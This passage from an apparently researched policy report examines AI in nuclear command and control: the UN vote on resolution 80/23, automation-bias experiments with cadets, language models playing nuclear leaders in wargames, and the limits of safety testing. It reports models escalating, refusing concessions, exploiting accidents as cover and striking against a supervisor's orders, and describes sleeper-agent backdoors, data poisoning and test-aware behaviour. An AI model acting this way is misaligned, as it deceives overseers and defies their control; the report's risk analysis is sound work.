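Mexico introduced the resolution after consultations that began in July 2025. The UN General Assembly's record of the draft lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors, none of which has nuclear weapons. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

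The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists nine opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of these have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained, so the other three abstained. The vote is good evidence of what states without nuclear weapons want, but it does not show that any nuclear-armed state has adopted the resolution's terms, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

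| State | Vote on 80/23 | Promise on human control |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom | Against | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions |
| United States | Against | The same, plus section 1638 and the Biden–Xi wording |
| China | Abstained | The decision to use |
| India | Abstained | The decision to use |
| Pakistan | Abstained | None in its statement before the committee vote |
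| Russia | Against | None in its statement before the committee vote |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None in their statements before the committee vote |

The three Western powers gave their reasons in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which the French delegate delivered for all of them on 31 October. They said the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and they repeated their commitment to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The Trump administration has therefore endorsed the wider wording of 2022, not just the narrower wording that Biden agreed with Xi, although the resolution's preamble credits the wider wording only to France and the United Kingdom.

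The reason given for voting against the resolution, despite promising human control, has some merit. The preamble welcomes AI that could help verify disarmament but does not mention uses inside nuclear command, such as weeding out false alarms. Still, this seems a weak reason to vote no rather than abstain, as Japan did over the balance between risks and opportunities. The resolution's other requests may have mattered more. It asks nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put human control into practice and, national security permitting, to inform other governments voluntarily about how they do it. The three powers' own promise lets them decide whether to do either.

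The United States also objected more broadly, voting the same day against a general resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5. During that debate, its delegation warned of a global governance regime that would centralise control over a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. France and the United Kingdom did not oppose the general resolution, so they seem to have objected specifically to the nuclear one.

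Some of the resolution's supporters also had doubts about it. Switzerland voted for it but complained that it did not address what is specific to human control over nuclear weapons, and that it conflated general digital faults with weaknesses specific to AI. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Both statements appear in the UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript that may contain small errors.

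There is also a gap in who the resolution addresses. Its demand for human control applies to everyone, but its request for published policies goes to "nuclear-weapon States", which in the language of the Non-Proliferation Treaty means only the P5. Israel and Pakistan could say that the request does not concern them. (India and North Korea both call themselves nuclear-weapon states, so they would have a harder time.)

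### Russia, India and Pakistan

In the debate recorded in the UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate called the resolution premature. He argued that states have no shared definition of artificial intelligence or of human control, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations. He also thought it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from wider questions of strategic stability, and wanted the discussion held mainly among states with nuclear weapons.

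The complaint about definitions is fair, and Su and colleagues make a similar one, but they conclude that states should work on the definitions. The resolution itself calls for "common understandings" on human control. Russia prefers to confine the discussion to strategic stability talks between nuclear powers, but such talks are scarce at present. Kimball notes that New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, expired early in 2026, so the discussion could be delayed for a long time. Russia could also have rejected the resolution and still made a promise in its own words, as the Western three did, but its statement contained none.

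India did make such a promise when its delegate said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". India abstained because it saw no common understanding of the concepts, believed that AI could improve nuclear command, and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. Its promise therefore covers about as much as the Biden–Xi statement, and India plainly intends to remain free to use AI for warning and decision support.

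Pakistan's position is less clear. Before the committee vote, its delegate explained its position on nine other nuclear texts but did not mention the one on AI, so its abstention is compatible with almost any policy. Knowing more would be useful because Pakistan's leaders may have less than a minute to judge an incoming missile, which gives them an unusually strong incentive to automate their warning system.

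### The sentence missing from the 2023 declaration

In 2023 the US State Department drew up a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and invited other governments to endorse it. The original draft included the three-power sentence on informing and executing nuclear decisions as a best practice, but Shanahan notes that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. He gives no reason for the change, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

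One plausible reason is that opponents of nuclear weapons objected to the sentence. Saying that a human must make the decision to use nuclear weapons implies that a human may make it, and calling this a responsible practice suggests that there is a responsible way to start a nuclear war. The State Department wanted signatures from many states without nuclear weapons. Some of them consider any use of nuclear weapons unlawful, and by signing they would have endorsed a procedure for using them. Another possible explanation is that the sentence seemed not worth an argument, because it would have imposed nothing on most of the signatories.

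Governments care about implications of this kind. In the 2025 debates, New Zealand objected to the phrase "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" in a different resolution, arguing that it implies nuclear rhetoric can be responsible. Zimbabwe voted for resolution 80/23 but said it did so "not as a license for any use or threat of use".

The reply to the objection is that restricting a practice does not mean approving of it. The two-person rule does not make a nuclear launch lawful, and it would be odd for an opponent of nuclear weapons to want the rule abolished. Leaders of nuclear-armed states already have the authority to order a launch. Leaving the sentence out of a declaration would not reduce that authority, but it would remove a commitment not to hand parts of the process to machines.

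Drafters can also address the objection by adding language on disarmament. Resolution 80/23 calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, demands human control "pending" that elimination, and states that reducing nuclear risk is no substitute for disarmament. New Zealand voted for it on those terms, and Austria, a leading supporter of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, sponsored it. The Seoul blueprint included only a single clause about a world free of nuclear weapons, which the United States could also accept. This suggests that the objecting states mostly oppose a sentence on human control that appears without such language, as in the 2023 draft, and object much less to the principle.

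Governments could also advertise human control as a contribution to nuclear safety while they expand their arsenals, which could relieve some of the pressure to disarm. Iran and Zimbabwe both voted in favour but insisted that risk reduction must not replace disarmament. Better drafting can do little to prevent such a substitution, because that depends on what the nuclear-armed states do next.

### The position in 2026

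Resolution 80/23 placed its subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026. Any successor must pass a committee that remains divided on nuclear questions. In October 2026 that committee adopted a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with China and Russia against and the United States and France among 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference had ended in May without consensus. According to the ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, what 80/23 can achieve is limited mainly by the same divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states, along with rivalry and uneven commitments.

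Separately, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US government announced a US-China channel for AI incidents and a US-China dialogue on AI. Creating the dialogue does not in itself widen the promise that Biden and Xi made, but it would be an obvious place to work out what "the decision to use nuclear weapons" covers. Jiang had proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control" that same month.

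The published summary of the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". State A could begin by publishing a short list of the actions in its warning chain that need a person's approval. If the list included changes to the filter's threshold but not individual discards, State B would at least know what State A had promised and what it had left to the machine.

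## What do experiments show about human checks and AI advice in a crisis?

Requiring a person to approve alerts lowers risk only if that person rejects some of the false ones. Two kinds of experiments are relevant. In one, people identify aircraft using advice that may be wrong. In the other, language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states, which gives some idea of how such models might behave as advisers. None of the human participants were serving warning or launch officers.

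### Following wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to act on a machine's wrong guidance (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement.

Armed forces have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed and three people died, partly because established practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft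 as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults from the general public, not soldiers, in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received a recommendation supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then switch answers. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still being tested. A random draw decided whether the recommendation was right.

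Horowitz and Kahn estimate that participants with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Their explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this.

The top of that curve is based on very few people. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, and the average background score was 0.23, while the highest was 0.86. The advice was often right, so it is more useful to compare how often switching was correct. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches by those with little AI background were to the right answer, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This does not show that teaching people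 about AI would help, because Horowitz and Kahn measured background with a questionnaire and did not vary it experimentally.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

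The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures understate how often bad advice worked, because they appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences between the groups, they got 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. So a cadet gave in to wrong advice about one time in twelve. (The measure also ignores cases in which the participant was already wrong and the AI confirmed the mistake.)

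Kahn and colleagues found no such difference in algorithm aversion, which they put at about 45 per cent in both groups. That figure is probably too high. The total number of trials is about what one would expect if it included those in which the AI agreed with a participant's first answer. Participants who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then be counted as averse to algorithms.

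The reason the cadets did better is unclear. They knew more about AI, but in the analysis of wrong advice, only belonging to the West Point group had a detectable effect. AI background, trust in AI and practice scores did not. The academy's training or the kind of people it admits could explain the difference. The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots with well-known faults became popular in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is fair, but people's trust in something labelled "AI" could still have changed.

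The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it often would be. In the experiment, however, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets' extra trust was misplaced. State A's officers could make the same mistake with their filter's 99 per cent test score.

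### Training, explanations and extra time

Neither aircraft experiment tested whether training helps people catch errors, because neither gave a course to some participants and not others. Neither varied explanations of the AI's advice. In the harder rounds, the time limit fell from ten seconds to seven and the aircraft was more heavily obscured. Switching rose by three or four percentage points in those rounds, but it is impossible to tell how much of that was due to haste. The limit also applied to the first answer, so the experiments provide no evidence on giving people longer to think about a recommendation.

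Kahn and colleagues cite two reviews that help a little. Romeo and Conti (2025) found that the best designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently, while explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better filter for nuclear warnings may therefore make officers less attentive, so someone estimating State A's risk cannot multiply the filter's error rate from one test by the officers' error rate from another.

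Cadets in the trials used to measure automation bias could check the AI's advice by looking at the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one identifying feature was completely hidden and nobody could verify the answer. The one-in-twelve figure therefore applies to people who have independent evidence. An officer who sees only what the filter has passed on is in a much worse position. This supports the Future of Life Institute's proposal for a second source of information alongside any probabilistic AI, but only if the second source does not share the first one's faults.

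The experiments did not cover errors of omission. Participants always had an aircraft to identify, whereas State A's filter may discard a real launch, leaving its officers with nothing to question. Individual vigilance also wouldn't help much if the rules were at fault. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the result may be just as bad even though no operator shows any bias.

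### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on simulated crises. In each simulation, one language model played eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three opening situations: calm, an invasion and a cyberattack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), all five models escalated at first, often unpredictably, and tended towards arms races. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained further on human ratings of its answers, was the most aggressive.

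However, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that escalatory actions were less common than peaceful ones, and that violent or nuclear moves were rare outliers, though most of the models produced some. They also describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results in 12 newer models, where stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since extended this kind of evaluation to scenarios about proliferation and arms control.

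The most widely quoted figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

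The models chose from 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to pre-crisis positions. The other 21 ranged from diplomatic protest through conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions.

### What the 95 per cent counts

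Payne reports that "tactical nuclear use", which starts at 450 on his scale, occurred in 95 per cent of games. Confusingly, he gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering using nuclear weapons.

| Move | Value | Does a weapon explode in an attack? | At or above 450? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten the opponent's forces and demand withdrawal | 350 | No | No |
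| Tactical strike on a military target | 450 | Yes | Yes |
| Strike on a military base in the opponent's homeland | 575 | Yes | Yes |
| Several tactical strikes, with a threat of worse | 725 | Yes | Yes |
| Threaten major cities and demand surrender | 850 | No | Yes |
| Prepare a strategic strike as a last warning | 950 | No | Yes |
| Attack the capital and population centres | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |

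Two of the moves above the line are threats, so the 95 per cent figure, or 20 of the 21 games, may include games in which no state used a weapon. Payne notes that on three occasions a state threatened strategic attack before anyone had used a weapon. If those threats came in separate games, and no state used a weapon later in any of them, then states used weapons in 17 games, or 81 per cent, which is still a very high share.

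Some of the moves were accidents. Payne wanted to simulate the confusion of war, so the program gave each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of coming out one to three steps higher than the model had chosen. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of games. A side reached strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two were accidents by GPT-5.2, which had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other.

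The 95 per cent figure is also a share of games rather than of decisions, so a single move at 450 or above is enough to include a game of 20 turns. The models made about 650 moves in all, and Payne counts 28 at that level, excluding moves that ended a game.

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, even when it was losing badly. This result has had less attention but may be more worrying. The mildest choice the models made was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times, or 6.9 per cent of the total.

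### How much of this comes from the rules?

The rules of Payne's game favour escalation. Each turn, the side that makes the stronger move gains territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead wins the game. A threat against cities counts for no more than a lesser nuclear threat until someone has used a nuclear weapon, so a first tactical strike makes later threats more valuable. Nuclear war wears down both sides' forces, but the rules as Payne describes them include no civilian deaths.

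The prompts also encourage escalation. In the scenario about allies, the leader learns that backing down will look like weakness and drive partners to the rival. In another, the side that strikes first "will likely survive and dominate", and success requires "decisive nuclear action". A player that takes such instructions seriously will sometimes use nuclear weapons, and a person playing to win might do the same.

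Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave in certain ways. He argues that a familiar setting lets the models use relevant knowledge, that each model kept the same style whichever side it played, and that three models given the same material behaved very differently. For instance, Claude won mainly by controlled escalation, while GPT-5.2 was passive in games without a deadline. This is a good reply to the claim that the setting dictated everything, but it does not address the possibility that the rules and prompts raised the level of escalation for all three models, which is what matters for the 95 per cent figure.

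Payne's tournament had no human players, whose choices under the same rules could have shown how much of the models' behavior was due to the game. The nearest evidence is a 2024 study by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, which compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and did not properly account for differences between opponents. The comparison with experts makes it harder to attribute all of the models' behavior to the game. However, the study used an earlier generation of models and does not show what experts would have done in Payne's scenarios.

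GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave it a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He concedes that he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story because each deadline came with its own scenario. Two of the four deadline scenarios involved a threat to the survival of the state or the regime.

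Even so, an assessor who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have formed a badly mistaken view of it. The deadline was a final turn after which a losing side could not recover, not a limit on thinking time. A rule that delays a decision by ten minutes might help a hurried officer but do nothing about a model or leader acting as if this were the last chance.

In Payne's games, only the side that suffered an accident knew that it was one, and it could have said so in its public statement. In several games, a model considered exploiting the confusion instead. Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing. These results bear on crisis hotlines, which can clear up a mistake only if the side that made it wants to explain it and the other side believes the explanation.

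### Safeguards that researchers have varied

Most of these studies measure how people or models behave under one set of conditions, but judging a framework requires knowing what changes when a safeguard is added. Elbaum and Panter come closest to testing this. They took Rivera and colleagues' simulation, kept only the calm opening, and ran it ten times for each treatment with Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

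The experiments first varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, then restored the ordinary setting and added short instructions. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Treatment | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
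| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research on escalation, about 50 words | Not given | −8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

These simple changes had large effects. Nuclear actions across all nations and runs fell from about six at the ordinary setting to zero with the de-escalation instruction. Making the model write out a plan for avoiding escalation helped a lot, whereas giving it only information about escalation had little effect. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They add that Mistral was a hard test, because its developers had done less than others to train it against harmful answers.

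That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The score measures only escalation, so a model that always surrendered would score well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they could not judge whether the nations achieved their goals. They also tested a single model and left out the invasion and cyberattack scenarios, where pressure to escalate would presumably be greater. The nations still escalated over the 14 days under every treatment, though by less. Payne's results with deadlines also suggest that restraint shown in calm conditions may not last. According to Fujimoto and Benz, some of the models in Xu and colleagues' simulations launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands.

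Lowering a model's temperature makes it more likely to give its most probable answer. This helps if dangerous answers are rare, but it increases the risk if the most probable answer is itself dangerous.

None of the experiments whose methods are described here measured the effect of a second reviewer, a compulsory delay or a shorter menu of actions. If two officers each wrongly accept 8 per cent of false alerts, and their mistakes are independent, fewer than 1 per cent of false alerts will get past both. But officers who see the same screen and have been given the same assurance about how well the filter performed in tests will tend to make the same mistakes. An experiment could measure how much a second reviewer helps under those conditions.

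### From players to advisers

Payne writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." He argues that his work is still relevant because AI already supports intelligence analysis and may come to influence target selection and assessments of escalation. Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer at US European Command who might feed a model data on Russian troop movements and ask it for ways to deter an attack.

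A model that only advises can have an effect only if people accept its suggestions. It might well be less aggressive than a model playing a president, because it would not normally receive a prompt about its personal legacy and the shame of retreat. But its influence could be harder to notice. These studies did not test whether the models' unwillingness to make concessions carries over to advice. If it did, a leader might receive five options that include no concession, and could examine all five sceptically without ever considering one.

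The aircraft experiments have a different weakness, which is that their "AI" was a line of text recommending one of two answers. A language model gives reasons and can respond to objections, which may make its mistakes more persuasive or may give an alert reader more to check. The experiments also had trivial stakes. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become more wary of algorithms as stakes rise, so officers in a real crisis might reject more warnings, both false ones, like the one a Soviet officer dismissed in 1983, and true ones.

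Warning and launch officers differ from cadets in age, experience and, above all, drill. Drill could teach them to question a machine, or to follow a checklist that assumes the machine is right. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat their experiment with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. A test closer to real warning work would give serving warning officers a model's written assessment of a false alert, assign some of them a second reviewer or a compulsory pause, and count how many passed the alert on. A state could include this when it tests operators and machines together before fielding a system.

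## How far can testing show that a system is safe enough?

Tests measure how often a system fails under conditions that the testers choose. They give much weaker evidence about two other things that anyone deciding whether to put AI into nuclear command would want to know: how the system would behave in a kind of crisis that has never happened, and whether it fails once in a thousand times or once in a billion.

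The Federation of American Scientists memo of June 2025 calls for trials on realistic data, trials with operators and simulated attacks, but does not mention retesting a system after an update. In February 2025, the federation held a workshop for 30 specialists in nuclear weapons and AI. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the specialists knew of no agreed US metrics for judging where AI belongs in nuclear command, or for comparing AI with changes that do not need it.

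### Realistic data

In the simplest test, testers give the system data like what it would handle in service and count its mistakes. This measures its ordinary error rate and may show that it is worse than whatever it would replace. But a single accuracy figure is almost useless for attack warnings, because attacks are so rare. A program that always reported "no nuclear attack" would have been right every day since the bombing of Nagasaki. Testers therefore have to count false alarms and missed attacks separately.

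Engineers can learn a lot about the filter's false alarm rate from real data, since State A's satellites regularly detect fires, gas flares and rocket launches. Real data is much less useful for estimating how often the filter would miss an attack. Nobody has a recording of a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to rely on test flights and simulations. The Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023) points out that AI systems have often failed in the real world even after training on real data, which is a reason to trust simulated data even less. A filter that catches 99 per cent of simulated attacks might catch a smaller share of real ones.

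Conditions also change after the test. Engineers call this distribution shift, and the Federation of American Scientists workshop report lists it as a known weakness of AI. A rival's new rocket fuel or a newly opened gas field could produce hot spots unlike any in the test set.

Some players in the exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues suggested getting realistic crisis data by leaving the AI systems on during a crisis and measuring their accuracy without relying on them. It is hard to think of another source of such data. However, officers who can see the output may be unable to ignore it, so it would be safer if only engineers saw it, and only afterwards.

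A test result also holds only for the use the testers had in mind. The technical experts in the same exercise were more comfortable with an algorithm that suggests ideas for people to verify than with one whose output counts as verification. A 2 per cent error rate might be tolerable in suggestions that analysts then investigate, but very dangerous in the final check before an alert reaches the president.

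### Operators under strain

Trials with tired, distracted or hurried operators can find faults that no test of the software alone would reveal, such as a low-confidence mark on the screen that tired officers overlook. They could also measure how often serving officers defer to wrong advice, as the West Point experiment did for cadets.

False warnings of a nuclear attack are hard to test realistically because they are so rare that an officer might see at most one in a career. Testers who stage 20 in a night get plenty of data, but from officers who are expecting trouble, while those who space them realistically get almost no data. Testers could insert fake warnings into ordinary shifts without telling anyone, but a fake that reached people outside the test would itself be a false alarm. They can also easily keep officers awake all night, but no exercise can make those officers believe that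 their families may be dead in half an hour.

The results are therefore more trustworthy as comparisons than as absolute rates. If officers with a second reviewer pass on half as many false alerts as officers without one, the second reviewer probably helps in service too, even if both measured rates are wrong. A trial in a system's first month may also overstate how well officers will perform in its fifth year. Workshop participants warned that human skills may fade as people come to rely on machines.

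### Attackers and hidden behaviour

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, a friendly team attacks the system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing how both the AI and its operators behave under a range of known attacks, including poisoned training data and hidden instructions in a model's input.

If State A's red team finds that gas burners lit in a certain sequence get a high score from the filter, it has strong evidence of a real weakness, and the engineers can work on it. Fifty failed attacks are much weaker evidence of safety, because an enemy may know of an attack the team didn't try. Ordinary error rates don't rule this out either, since a case that fools the filter once in a million random events may never appear in testing, but an attacker can search for it and present it on purpose.

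Participants in Wehsener and colleagues' project thought that there were too few red teams for AI and that these teams should share their findings. They also saw the limits of certification. One technical participant argued that the need for red teams is an admission that "we will not be able to certify our way to AI Safety".

Testing can also miss behaviour that appears only under specific conditions. The workshop report describes "sleeper agents", AI systems that seem harmless until they meet a trigger that an attacker has hidden in them. It cites a 2024 study by the AI company Anthropic, whose title states that such deception can persist through safety training. If the trigger is a string of a dozen unlikely words, ordinary testing will almost never find it.

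The same gap can open without any attacker, because some language models behave differently when they recognise a test. Invented country names or an unusually tidy scenario might be enough to give the test away. A model that advises on a crisis could then recommend caution in every exercise and something else in service. Testers can make this less likely by replaying genuine message traffic, clutter included. For nuclear attack, though, the disguise has an odd limit. Every attack that the model had ever handled would have been an exercise, so a real one would look to it like another test, and nobody knows in which direction that would push its advice. (State A's filter is a simple classifier and has no such ability, so this concern applies to language models and agents.)

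### Retesting after an update

In a conventional program, engineers can change one rule and then check the parts that depend on it, but retraining a classifier can change all of its internal numbers at once. An update that teaches State A's filter to recognise industrial fires might make it worse at spotting launches through thin cloud. The old test results would not reveal this, because they came from the filter before the update.

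Engineers can rerun the old test cases on the new version of the filter to catch old faults that have come back. But if they keep adjusting the filter until it passes, the test set gradually turns into training data, and each pass is weaker evidence that the filter is safe. Every update therefore needs some new test cases, which are scarce for nuclear attacks.

State A could avoid the problem by never updating the filter, but the filter would then become outdated as missiles and industry change, and known security flaws would go unfixed. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has urged the Pentagon to include repeated testing and continuing user feedback in its weapons policy. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the audit's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five.

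### What a clean record can prove

If a system passes all *n* independent trials, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A system that fails with probability *p* on each trial has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all of them. The bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, and any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. It comes to about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

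Even if the system had passed all 10,000 of State A's test cases, its failure rate could still have been 3 in 10,000. To show that the rate is below one in ten million per trial, State A would need about 30 million trials without a failure, or about 47 million with one failure. If State A's sensors record 10,000 launch-like events a year, 30 million trials would take 3,000 years.

A simulator could run 30 million trials much faster. But the rule assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same conditions as real service. Thirty million variations on one simulated fire are not independent, so they count as something closer to one trial. The rule also assumes the system stays the same, so every update sets *n* back to zero unless the engineers can argue that the change was harmless.

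The historical record is short on this scale. At the same level of confidence, roughly 80 years without an accidental nuclear detonation rule out only a yearly rate above about 4 per cent. Even this overstates the evidence, because forces and warning systems have changed so much that the 80 years hardly count as trials of one system.

### Where "one in ten million" comes from

Saltini and Pan give one in 10,000,000 per year as an example of their maximum probability of accidental launch. They do not derive this figure but model it on a goal that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had defined by 1986, under which a reactor accident should release large amounts of radioactive material less than once in 1,000,000 years of reactor operation. Their figure is ten times stricter, but they do not explain why the factor should be ten. Nuclear war could easily be thousands of times worse than a reactor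 accident, which would be a reason for a much lower limit. But a limit that no state could meet might have no effect.

US officials had earlier tried to derive a limit from the toll of natural disasters. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a Defense Department study that assumed the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. The resulting limits were one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 years for the less powerful atomic bombs. Under the criterion in a 1957 report from Sandia, the US laboratory responsible for the safety of whole weapons, accidental detonations should be expected to kill no more Americans a year than natural disasters do.

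Martin Hellman of Stanford University later applied the 1957 criterion to full-scale nuclear war. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, he calculated that the highest acceptable risk is about 0.0005 per cent a year, or one war in 200,000 years. This limit is at least derived from a criterion, but few people today would agree that a nuclear war is acceptable as long as it kills no more people on average than floods and hurricanes.

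The United States adopted a standard for the weapons themselves in 1968. Until then, Weaver writes, it was often unclear whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or all of them, whether it covered a year or a lifetime, and whether it assumed an accident had happened. Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, specified these terms. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the chance that faulty components cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any one accident, such as a fire or a plane crash. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) gives the later wording, which counts any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

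| Standard | Event | Limit | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Defense Department study | Accidental explosion of a hydrogen bomb | 1 in 100,000 | Year |
| Walske, normal conditions | Nuclear detonation from faulty components | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Weapon lifetime |
| Walske, accidents | Nuclear detonation from faulty components | 1 in 1,000,000 | Accident |
| US reactor goal | Large radioactive release | 1 in 1,000,000 | Reactor-year |
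| Hellman, using the 1957 criterion | Full-scale nuclear war | 1 in 200,000 | Year |
| Saltini and Pan's example | Accidental nuclear launch | 1 in 10,000,000 | Year |

The unit in which a limit is stated matters at least as much as its size. A country with 100 reactors that only just meet the reactor goal should expect a large release about once in 10,000 years. Similarly, if State A has 10,000 launch-like events a year, keeping accidental launches below one in ten million years means keeping them below one in 100 billion events. Saltini and Pan do not make it fully clear whether their limit applies to one state or the whole world, though they write that each nuclear-armed state should stay below it.

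### How weapon designers claim one in a million

No laboratory could have shown by testing alone that its weapons met Walske's limits. Weaver explains that too few weapons had been in accidents to give meaningful statistics, and that the range of possible accidents was too wide to test. Wolfgang calls a failure rate of one in a million "almost impossible to verify", because the tests would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the laboratories would ever build. Under the 3/*n* rule, verifying that rate would take 3 million parts.

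Sandia's engineers turned to design instead. When they began testing components in fires and other harsh conditions, they found that many of their basic assumptions were false. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and impact could force switches closed. The engineers showed the wreckage to managers and visiting officials in what they called the "burned board room". The tests were good at revealing that a weapon was unsafe but could not prove that it was safe.

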